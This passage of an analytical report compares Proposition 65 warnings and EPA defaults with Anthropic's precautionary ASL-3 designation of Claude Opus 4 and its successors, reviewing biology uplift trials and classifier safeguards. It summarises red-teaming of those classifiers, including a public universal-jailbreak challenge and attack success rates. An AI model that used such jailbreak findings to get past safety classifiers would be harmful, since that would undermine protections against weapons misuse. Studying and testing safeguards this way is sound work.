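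A warning can therefore be much cheaper than a test. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which administers the list, collected figures from businesses in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024). One lawyer estimated that a company selling 15 models of bicycle or motorcycle could spend more than $50,000 a year testing their parts. OEHHA estimates that revising a warning label costs about $1,330 per product, which would be a one-time cost of roughly $20,000 for all 15 models. The lawyer was arguing against a new rule, so his estimate may be high, but testing would have to cost far less than he estimated to be as cheap as a label.

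Some businesses do prove that they don't need to warn anyone. In 2015, a California appeal court accepted evidence from Beech-Nut and other food companies that their fruit products exposed people to too little lead to require a warning, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Of Appeal Upholds “Safe Harbor” Exemption From Prop 65 Warnings*. A food company probably loses more customers over a cancer or birth-defect warning than a maker of industrial chillers does. As in the cost model for AI developers, companies have more reason to test when the label would cost them more money.

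### Warnings from businesses that hadn't tested

Several businesses and trade associations told OEHHA that they put warnings on products to avoid lawsuits, whether or not they knew of any significant exposure. Their statements are good evidence that the practice exists, but nobody knows how common it is. Businesses don't report their warnings to the state, and OEHHA knows of no study that has counted them. Some of the businesses also wanted the state to restrain private lawsuits, so they had a reason to emphasise litigation.

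Given two official warnings, many businesses chose the one that required them to know less about their products. When OEHHA rewrote its model warnings in 2016, it required the full-length version to name a chemical. It also allowed a short version that didn't have to name one, which it intended for very small packages and expected relatively few products to carry. OEHHA later found the short version on all kinds of products, including large ones with plenty of room for the full text. A trade group for outdoor power equipment confirmed that many businesses had switched to it. An AI developer has a similar choice between saying only that it can't rule out a danger and saying which results led it to that conclusion.

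OEHHA has since changed the rule so that, from January 2025, a short warning must name at least one chemical for each type of harm it mentions. Businesses have until January 2028 to switch and may keep selling stock they labelled before then. OEHHA's main reasons were that consumers can't look up a risk without knowing which chemical is involved, and that unnecessary warnings make the necessary ones harder to notice. It also hoped that having to name a chemical would encourage businesses to find out whether their products exposed anyone to it.

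The evidence behind the change is thin in places. OEHHA's staff sorted 440 inquiries from April 2023 and judged that 84 were about short warnings. They had to guess because consumers don't use the term. People who write to an agency also aren't typical shoppers. In an earlier survey that OEHHA commissioned, 66% of respondents said warnings were more helpful when they named a chemical. The survey measured what people prefer to read, which may differ from what changes their behaviour.

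The new rule also does not require testing. Business groups predicted that many companies would simply name the most likely chemical, such as lead in plant-based food. OEHHA replied that this was acceptable if the company had a reasonable basis for its choice, such as a supplier's safety data sheet. The rule may therefore lead to better-informed guesses but few new measurements. OEHHA first proposed the rule in 2021, let it stall and started again in 2023, according to Sidley's *New Changes to California's Proposition 65 Short-Form Warning Labels* (2025).

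Another way to restore testing is to make its results easier to use. OEHHA has set "safe harbour" levels for many chemicals, and a business whose product stays below them doesn't need to give a warning. DeMuro (2025) reports in *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65* that the agency's new director, Kristina Thayer, wants more capacity to develop such levels. A company can then compare its test result with a published number instead of commissioning its own study of what dose is safe. The scores that OpenAI sets in advance for its automated tests play a similar role.

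### Removing the hazard to avoid the label

Proposition 65 also gives businesses a reason to remove listed chemicals from their products. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Silent Spring Institute interviewed 32 business leaders about this, according to The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds*. Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows* reports that 81% of them used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid when buying from suppliers, and 69% used it to ask suppliers what their ingredients contained. Nearly 80% of the companies had reformulated products to avoid warnings, according to Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals*.

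These interviews show how the law can change a company's decisions, but not how much exposure it prevented. Knox and colleagues tried to measure that using a national survey that tests Americans' blood and urine, following 37 chemicals from 1999 to 2016. California listed 11 of the chemicals before this period, 11 during it and 4 afterwards. The other 11 were unlisted but closely related to listed ones. Where they had measurements from before and after a listing, the researchers compared the change among Californians with the change among people elsewhere.

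Levels of a chemical generally fell across the country whether or not California had listed it. This could mean the law made little difference, because public concern and other regulation were already reducing exposure. But manufacturers that reformulate for California usually change the product they sell everywhere, so a successful law would also have lowered levels in other states. Comparing Californians with other Americans can't distinguish these explanations well. The survey also visits only 15 locations a year and wasn't designed to compare states.

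Some companies also appear to have replaced one hazard with another. After California listed bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics, the median level in people fell by 15%, while the level of bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative that wasn't on the list, rose by 20%. An AI developer might similarly train a model to be weak at a task the developer's thresholds cover while the model improves at a dangerous task those thresholds don't cover.

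The research in favour of the law comes from a small group of people. Claudia Polsky and Megan Schwarzman, who defended it in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2020), also worked on the interviews and the blood and urine study. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that some of the funding for the blood and urine study came from payments in Proposition 65 cases. Independent replication would be valuable, though these ties don't make the findings wrong and the result on unlisted chemicals doesn't favour the law.

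Competitors seem to have influenced each other more by changing their products than by labeling them. David Roe, a lawyer who helped write the law, said that once one brand removed a toxic chemical, its competitors felt they had to do the same or be the only product on the shelf with a cancer warning. His account, published by Stanford Law School, is a supporter's recollection, not a measurement. If he is right, the pressure came from shoppers who could compare two products side by side and thought worse of the one with the warning. A danger designation for an AI model puts similar pressure on a rival only if customers or governments think worse of the model that carries it.

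### Default assumptions at the EPA

The EPA uses default assumptions when scientists don't know which theory of a chemical's effects is correct. It assumes, for example, that a substance that causes cancer in animals can cause it in humans, that humans are at least as sensitive as the most sensitive species tested, and that at low doses risk is proportional to dose. Most of these assumptions are more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. A company that thinks a default is wrong for its chemical can submit evidence, but it has to persuade the agency.

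In 1994, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the EPA's use of defaults. In the part of its report called *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the committee found it reasonable to use defaults but criticised the agency for never clearly stating what evidence would displace one. In practice, the EPA seemed to wait for a consensus among knowledgeable scientists. The committee warned that without stated criteria, officials could set defaults aside for political reasons, and nobody would know what evidence to collect. But criteria that were too rigid could turn the defaults into fixed rules.

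The committee couldn't agree on the criteria either. One member, Adam Finkel, wanted the EPA to prefer scientifically plausible assumptions that avoided seriously underestimating risk. Two others, Roger McClellan and Warner North, wanted estimates that reflected the best current science, whether or not they were cautious. The dispute was partly about how much to value safety, which more data could not have settled. AI developers that write "cannot rule out" into a policy leave the same question open.

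Methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, shows how new data can replace a default assumption. Mice and rats that breathed high concentrations developed tumours, hamsters didn't, and studies of exposed people were inconclusive. The EPA first scaled the animal results to humans by body surface area and estimated a risk of about 4.1 cancers per million people exposed to one microgram per cubic metre of air. Researchers then studied how animals and human tissue break the chemical down, and concluded that the tumours came from a product of one chemical pathway that matters mainly at high doses and is less active in humans than in mice. After outside review, the EPA cut its estimate almost ninefold, to 0.47 per million.

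This evidence was also limited, because it rested on a mathematical model of how the body processes the chemical, and nobody could directly observe cancers at such low risks. One later analysis that accounted for uncertainty in the model's inputs suggested that a cautious agency should have raised its estimate instead of lowering it.

The EPA kept its default for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent used to degrease metal. Its risk estimate came from liver tumours in a strain of mice particularly prone to them. Some scientists argued that the tumours arose through a process to which human livers might be much less sensitive. In 1987, the EPA's Science Advisory Board held a workshop on the question and called this explanation "plausible but unproven". The board declined to endorse a departure from the default and encouraged more research. The EPA drafted a revision that year but never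 finalised it, and had still not revised its assessment when the committee reported in 1994. The old estimate survived partly because the new evidence was incomplete and partly because the review stalled.

The committee chose these case studies, so they can't show how often defaults survive good evidence against them. They do suggest that the work of challenging a default tends to fall to companies. In every case the committee discussed, departing from the default lowered the estimate of risk, although the committee noted that new data could also raise one. Companies have much more reason to pay for studies that might lower an estimate than for ones that might raise it. The EPA seldom reopened an assessment on its own initiative. The committee described the EPA's review of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of combustion, as one of the few revisions the agency had started because of new science.

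Companies also had less reason to challenge a default when they would have to control their pollution anyway. Under the Clean Air Act, factories had to install the best available control technology. Most factories emitted several pollutants, and the same equipment usually controlled all of them. The committee observed that industry might therefore gain little from removing any single chemical from the list. The same applies to AI developers when one set of classifiers and security controls serves a whole family of models, because clearing one model wouldn't let them switch the safeguards off.

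### Where AI models differ from chemicals

A chemical stays the same, so a company that spends ten years disproving a default can benefit for decades. Developers replace AI models quickly, so they have less to gain from challenging a designation, and a review as slow as the one for trichloroethylene would be almost useless. Evidence that a model is safe is also of little use in judging a more capable successor, whereas evidence of danger generally carries over. A designation that is never lifted is therefore less suspicious than a chemical default that lasts for decades.

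Some research could still be useful for later models. In 1991, the EPA accepted that certain chemicals caused kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that humans don't have in detectable amounts. It published criteria for identifying other chemicals that worked this way, so that later assessments could use the finding. The conclusion was open to dispute, because one researcher proposed a mechanism that might also affect people. But AI developers could similarly study which steps of weapons work novices fail at even with good instructions. They could then test each new model on those steps instead of repeating the whole study.

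Developers also write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. OEHHA can't shift the burden of proof under Proposition 65, because that would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature and a finding that the change furthered the law's purposes. A business can't remove a chemical from the list, but Anthropic could drop its own default. The company policies also don't give private plaintiffs a right to collect penalties for a missing designation. The fear of lawsuits that led Californian businesses to over-warn therefore does little to explain why developers designate models, and developers face less outside pressure to keep designating them.

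The most important difference is that a Proposition 65 warning only adds a few words to a package and protects nobody if it is unnecessary, while a designation brings safeguards. These cost far more, but they can stop real misuse if the developer's doubts turn out to be justified. Once a developer has built them, the temptation to skip the test becomes more like the one Californian businesses face, as the cost model predicts. Even then, the designation ensures that the new model has working safeguards.

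## Anthropic's biological-weapons designation and the models that followed

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards before it had finished testing whether the model needed them. It had decided to do this for its next most advanced model after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to run under the baseline ASL-2 protections. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon.

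Anthropic said it made the decision because it wanted to have the protections ready before a model needed them, and because it expected to revise them repeatedly and wanted to get started. Both reasons would have applied to a harmless model too, so the decision alone is weaker evidence of how dangerous Opus 4 was than the test results are.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic reported the results in the Claude 4 system card, the technical document it published with the models. In one test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity specialists, graded the plans.

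The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 therefore gave an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was below that limit, but the company thought the result was too close to it to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with groups this small, since the uplift would have reached 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

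The trial couldn't have shown that the model was dangerous either. Anthropic had set the threshold for significant additional risk at 5 times uplift, or a gain of 80 percentage points. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high, a gain of 75 points. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open. All the participants also made critical errors, and writing a plan doesn't test laboratory skill, access to materials or persistence.

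Other tests gave mixed results. In two long virology tasks, the model used software tools to work through the steps of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as safe, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold, and anything in between as a reason to investigate further. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. On virology questions with images, Opus 4 did better than the average expert, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared.

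Outside testers were more worried than one would expect from the scores alone. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some steps toward a weapon, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These judgments probably reflect things that a multiple-choice test misses, but Anthropic published only short summaries, so readers can't tell what the testers saw.

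Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. However, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the range requiring further investigation, and the planning trial had used an earlier, probably weaker version. Anthropic planned more analysis but didn't expect it to change the decision. It judged from the whole pattern of results, not the published cut-offs alone, that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold for stronger safeguards and Sonnet 4 wasn't.

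### The option to remove the safeguards

Anthropic called the designation a "precautionary, provisional action". It said in its announcement that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. The announcement included no deadline for this evaluation and no criteria for reaching that conclusion. The National Research Council had criticized the EPA's default assumptions on similar grounds.

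Anthropic does not appear to have used the option to return to ASL-2. In August 2025, it still described the safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution, and by then it had released a successor. In the third version of its policy, in 2026, Anthropic committed to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which largely rules out a return to ASL-2.

This isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. A finding that Opus 4 was safe would have been useful for only a few months, and Anthropic would still have needed the classifiers for any newer model it couldn't also show was safe.

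### How the label passed from model to model

Claude Opus 4.1 was the first model to inherit the designation. Anthropic said in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution, and referred readers to the Claude 4 system card for the reasons. The company's policy did not require a new assessment because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4.

Anthropic then extended the stronger safeguards to its mid-sized models. It had released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, but released its successor, Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3. It did not apply ASL-3 to every later model, and released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025.

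Anthropic's stated reason changed the next month. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company wrote that it applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". It used the same words in February 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The table shows the reasons and the main biology tests for six models. The assumed threshold is CBRN-3, and the next, CBRN-4, concerns help for state weapons programmes. Tests are listed under the threshold Anthropic assigned them to in May 2025, with newer tests of advanced biology under CBRN-4.

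| Model | Level | Anthropic's reason | Tests for CBRN-3 | Tests for CBRN-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 | Could not rule out CBRN-3 | Planning trial, expert red-teaming, five other tests | Two automated tests, red-teaming by one expert |
| Sonnet 4, May 2025 | ASL-2 | Below CBRN-3 | Same as Opus 4 | Two automated tests |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | ASL-3 | Precaution, as for Opus 4 | Three automated tests | Two automated tests |
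| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | ASL-3 | "Demonstrated capabilities" | Four automated tests | Automated tests, an uplift trial, two rounds of red-teaming |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 | "Demonstrated capabilities" | At least two automated tests | Automated tests, two uplift trials, two rounds of red-teaming |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 | "Demonstrated capabilities", with the level set by comparison with Opus 4.6 | Three automated tests | Two automated tests |

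Anthropic does not appear to have published a finding between May and November 2025 that the models had crossed CBRN-3. "Demonstrated capabilities" sounds like such a finding, but there are several reasons to doubt that Anthropic meant it as one. In each card, the next sentence is about strong performance across many evaluations, including tests of coding and reasoning, not about biological weapons. In its conclusions on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic says that the models had not crossed CBRN-4 but does not say whether they had crossed CBRN-3.

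The phrase is hardest to read as a finding in the case of Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote that the model scored below previously released models on all the CBRN tests. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards because Sonnet 4.6 performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6, which already had them. That comparison shows that Sonnet 4.6 needed no more protection than Opus 4.6, but not that either model needed ASL-3.

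Anthropic also contradicted the stronger reading in the same month, when it explained the third version of its policy and said its biology results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The wording seems to have become more confident without a published result to justify it. Dropping the hedge may still have been reasonable, because the models were improving and a model that helps experts more may well help novices more too. But Anthropic could have given that reason, and a reader who saw only the 2026 cards would think the company had settled a question it still considered open.

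### Where the testing went

In May 2025, Anthropic was already focusing its tests on ruling out ASL-4 for both new models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, rather than ASL-3 for Opus 4. Those results could still change which safeguards it applied. It still included Opus 4 in the planning trial and red-teaming for the ASL-3 threshold after it had decided on the safeguards.

By August, the designation was influencing how Anthropic tested Opus 4.1. Anthropic explained that because the model had ASL-3 protections, it concentrated on confirming that the model remained well below ASL-4. It ran only automated tests, without a human trial or expert red-teaming. These tests were voluntary, since its policy required none for such a small upgrade. While repeating them, Anthropic found that in the Claude 4 card it had misreported some scores on a test of whether models could help people evade the screening of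 DNA orders.

Anthropic resumed tests with people for the larger upgrades that followed, but mostly for the higher threshold. The planning trial and the 33 weapons questions don't appear among the biology tests for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Anthropic instead ran trials of whether the models helped people with advanced virology, and did red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In May 2025, by comparison, a single expert had spent two days on the ASL-4 red-teaming.

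In the expert trial, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models. Participants who used it scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, but their remaining errors made their protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, but acknowledged that this was less clear than it would like. It attributed part of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of state weapons programmes, since much of the relevant information is secret.

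Anthropic therefore moved its testing to the next threshold, as the cost model predicts for a developer whose safeguards are already running. For CBRN-3, it kept only the cheap tests, including the virology questions with images, even though it had called that test saturated in May 2025, meaning that models already scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. It dropped the more expensive tests of novices first, although they were better suited to settling the question the designation had left open.

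Quick tests of novice uplift had also stopped being informative, and Anthropic was supporting a longer laboratory study. It may have reduced the testing in its system cards partly because it expected better evidence from that study. Either way, expert time is scarce, and it probably did more good at a threshold where a bad result would have required new safeguards.

Anthropic also relied on comparisons between its own models, as it did when it set the level for Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 said that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had released in June. Such comparisons save a lot of work, and a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one with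 the same protections. But they depend on how well Anthropic understands the stronger model, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's later cards replaced the CBRN thresholds with two categories, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-1 more closely matches the question Anthropic left open in May 2025, which was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds.

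The June 2026 system card covers one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, although it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That judgment doesn't answer the original question. A model that can't help design a new weapon can still help a beginner make a known one, just as Anthropic could rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 while remaining unsure about ASL-3. A model could also help a well-funded team a great deal without making a beginner competent, because the team already has the laboratory skills the beginner lacks. To answer the question, Anthropic would need evidence about people with little training.

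Whether Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold now has less effect on what Anthropic does. The company committed to keep its ASL-3 protections whether or not anybody shows that a particular model needs them, and it did so before releasing its latest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, in September 2026. Supporters of precautionary designations can count this commitment as a success, because it made temporary safeguards permanent. It also removed most of the remaining reason to find out whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

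### The safeguards that later models inherited

The ASL-3 safeguards protect mainly against an attacker who needs detailed help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. This attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's defences on almost any question in a field. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so the attacker would also need one that doesn't.

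Anthropic's main defence is its classifiers. To build them, it listed prohibited uses of its models, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses that touch on weapons. It called this list a constitution, used it to generate artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. The first version covered only biological weapons. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers with legitimate needs, such as research organisations, from the classifiers.

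Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to break an earlier version of the classifiers, in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. They each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their answers usually contained less detail than an unprotected model would have given, partly because they moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

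These results don't apply directly to Opus 4. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones in the challenge and tuned them to block fewer harmless questions, so it acknowledged that they might be easier to beat. But it also ran an automated comparison using attacks that had drawn detailed answers out of a model. The version intended for release blocked 98.3% of these attacks, while an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks blocked 93.1%. Attackers who adapted to the new version would probably get through more often.

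Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on them. Against the later half, the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, although Anthropic warned that deployment could take days.

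The repair made false alarms more common. The share of advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5% in one test set. Anthropic thought it could reduce this by training on more examples of harmless biology. Most users would never notice the problem. In a separate Anthropic test, Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. The false alarms mainly affect biologists, and an average across all users does not show this. The repair also required extra computation, which Anthropic described as moderate.

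Even so, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak might be publicly available on up to one day in every five to ten. To find such jailbreaks early, it pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting one and hires companies to monitor internet forums and black markets. Later models could use this whole system from the day of their release, as Anthropic had hoped when it acted early.

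The design had changed by June 2026. When a question to Fable 5 triggers the biology safeguards, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. False alarms are therefore less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post reviewing the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the safeguards. His complaint is one user's impression and can't be compared with the 2025 percentages. It does suggest that, after a year of refinement, the safeguards still couldn't reliably tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, or that Anthropic had chosen to make them broader for a stronger model.

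### Cause and effect in a company's own records

Later models inherited working safeguards, but it is harder to say how much the designation contributed to them. Anthropic had published research on the classifiers in January 2025, before it released Sonnet 3.7 and decided to protect the next model, so the designation can't have started the work. It may have sped up the change from a research project to a product, since Anthropic had to reduce false alarms before a release date. But the company might have deployed the classifiers in 2025 anyway, because it was already worried about biological weapons. There is no way to observe what Anthropic would have done without the designation, and its own account of its motives can't settle the question.

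The same problem affects the evidence on testing. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results because they could help an attacker, and it published only a redacted version of the safeguards report. It may have privately run a test missing from a system card. If it did stop running a test, the reason could be the designation, that the test had become useless, or that models were coming out too fast.

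Anthropic also decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Its policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely attacks, and acknowledged that others could reasonably read it more strictly. That interpretation is sensible, since no defence stops everything, but a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose a standard it can meet.

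Outside reviewers can check only some of this. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre says it aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not evaluate the models directly.

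The most useful records are probably internal. Before each of the early ASL-3 decisions on major models, one Anthropic team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a second team criticised it. Those exchanges could show whether anybody proposed returning Opus 4 to ASL-2, what evidence they had, and why the company kept the safeguards.

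## What controlled trials later showed about the assumed danger

When Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it assumed that the model might significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make a biological weapon. A month later, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began the largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI models give novices this kind of help. The trial followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they attempted the main steps of building a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

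### How the trial worked

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus. For safety, the trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own.

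The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all without safety classifiers. The trial came close to testing Anthropic's assumption about Opus 4 without its new protections. But participants could switch freely between the companies' models, so even a clear result about mid-2025 models as a group would have left the status of Opus 4 itself uncertain.

The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. This made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

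Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, and one of the two senior authors works at METR. The funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for major AI developers, Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. They advised on parts of the trial's design but had no authority over the design. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers helped with the design and operations.

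Those ties call for some caution, although it is hard to say which result the developers would have preferred, because evidence of little danger would make their products look safer and evidence of danger would justify the precautions they had already taken. Blind assessment and a registered analysis also limited the funders' ability to influence the numbers.

### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

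| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids with a pipette (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in keeping cells alive came closest, and people with AI models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. The models were less useful for assembling DNA because they frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials.

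Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes a modest hindrance, no effect and a substantial benefit. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

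People with AI models also tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, since somebody who gets stuck near the end may eventually succeed, but the trial was too short to test this.

### Why the result doesn't settle the designation

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance (the study's "power") of detecting the difference.

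Given the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling.

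The trial provides some evidence against a very large effect. Anthropic had decided in 2025 that the risk was acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times, and the upper end of the interval for a typical task is 2.62. A sceptic could argue that the models of mid-2025 were safe by Anthropic's own standard.

But Anthropic applied its limit to plans for the whole process of acquiring a weapon, whereas the 2.62 figure is for one task. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely. Gains don't necessarily multiply like this, and Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Nobody knows whether gains would multiply over a complete weapons project.

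The trial also left out much of what such a project involves, including acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks. Many participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

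Even a much larger trial would leave people disagreeing about what counts as significant help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of subject experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, about the trial and what its results imply for the risk of an outbreak. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only a judgment, but Anthropic's threshold doesn't include even a rough conversion from uplift to outbreak risk.

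The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. After they saw the actual results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. The trial couldn't show whether Anthropic's designation was correct, but it gave people who had been arguing from benchmark scores a reason to expect less help from AI in the laboratory.

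### Anthropic's own trials

Anthropic has run several smaller trials. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, before it made the designation. The other trials tested what people could write, so they don't measure laboratory skill.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | 8 people in total | Basic laboratory procedures | No evidence of uplift |
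| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 novices | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 63% with the model, 25% without |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | 1.97 times uplift |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Protocols for virology and catastrophic scenarios | 64% with AI models, 37% without |

In the pilot, people did surprisingly well even without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, might be less of a barrier than many experts thought. The evidence was weak, because the pilot had only eight people and tested basic procedures. The later trial partly supports the idea, since more than half of the internet group kept cells alive. But few could assemble DNA or produce a virus, so knowing how to keep cells alive would still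 leave a novice well short of making one.

The written trials found larger gains than the laboratory trial. Novices' weapons plans scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, but access to Opus 4 and several other strong models did not clearly improve completion of the core laboratory tasks. The studies differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, so the difficulty of laboratory work may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that relied only on written plans would probably overestimate how much its model helps a novice in practice.

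The two most recent trials in the table tested experts, so they can't fill this gap. An expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a large gain for experts doesn't show that novices would benefit as much. Anthropic ran these trials mainly to judge higher thresholds. Even the best plans in the Mythos Preview trial had flaws. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models.

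### Did the evidence still matter?

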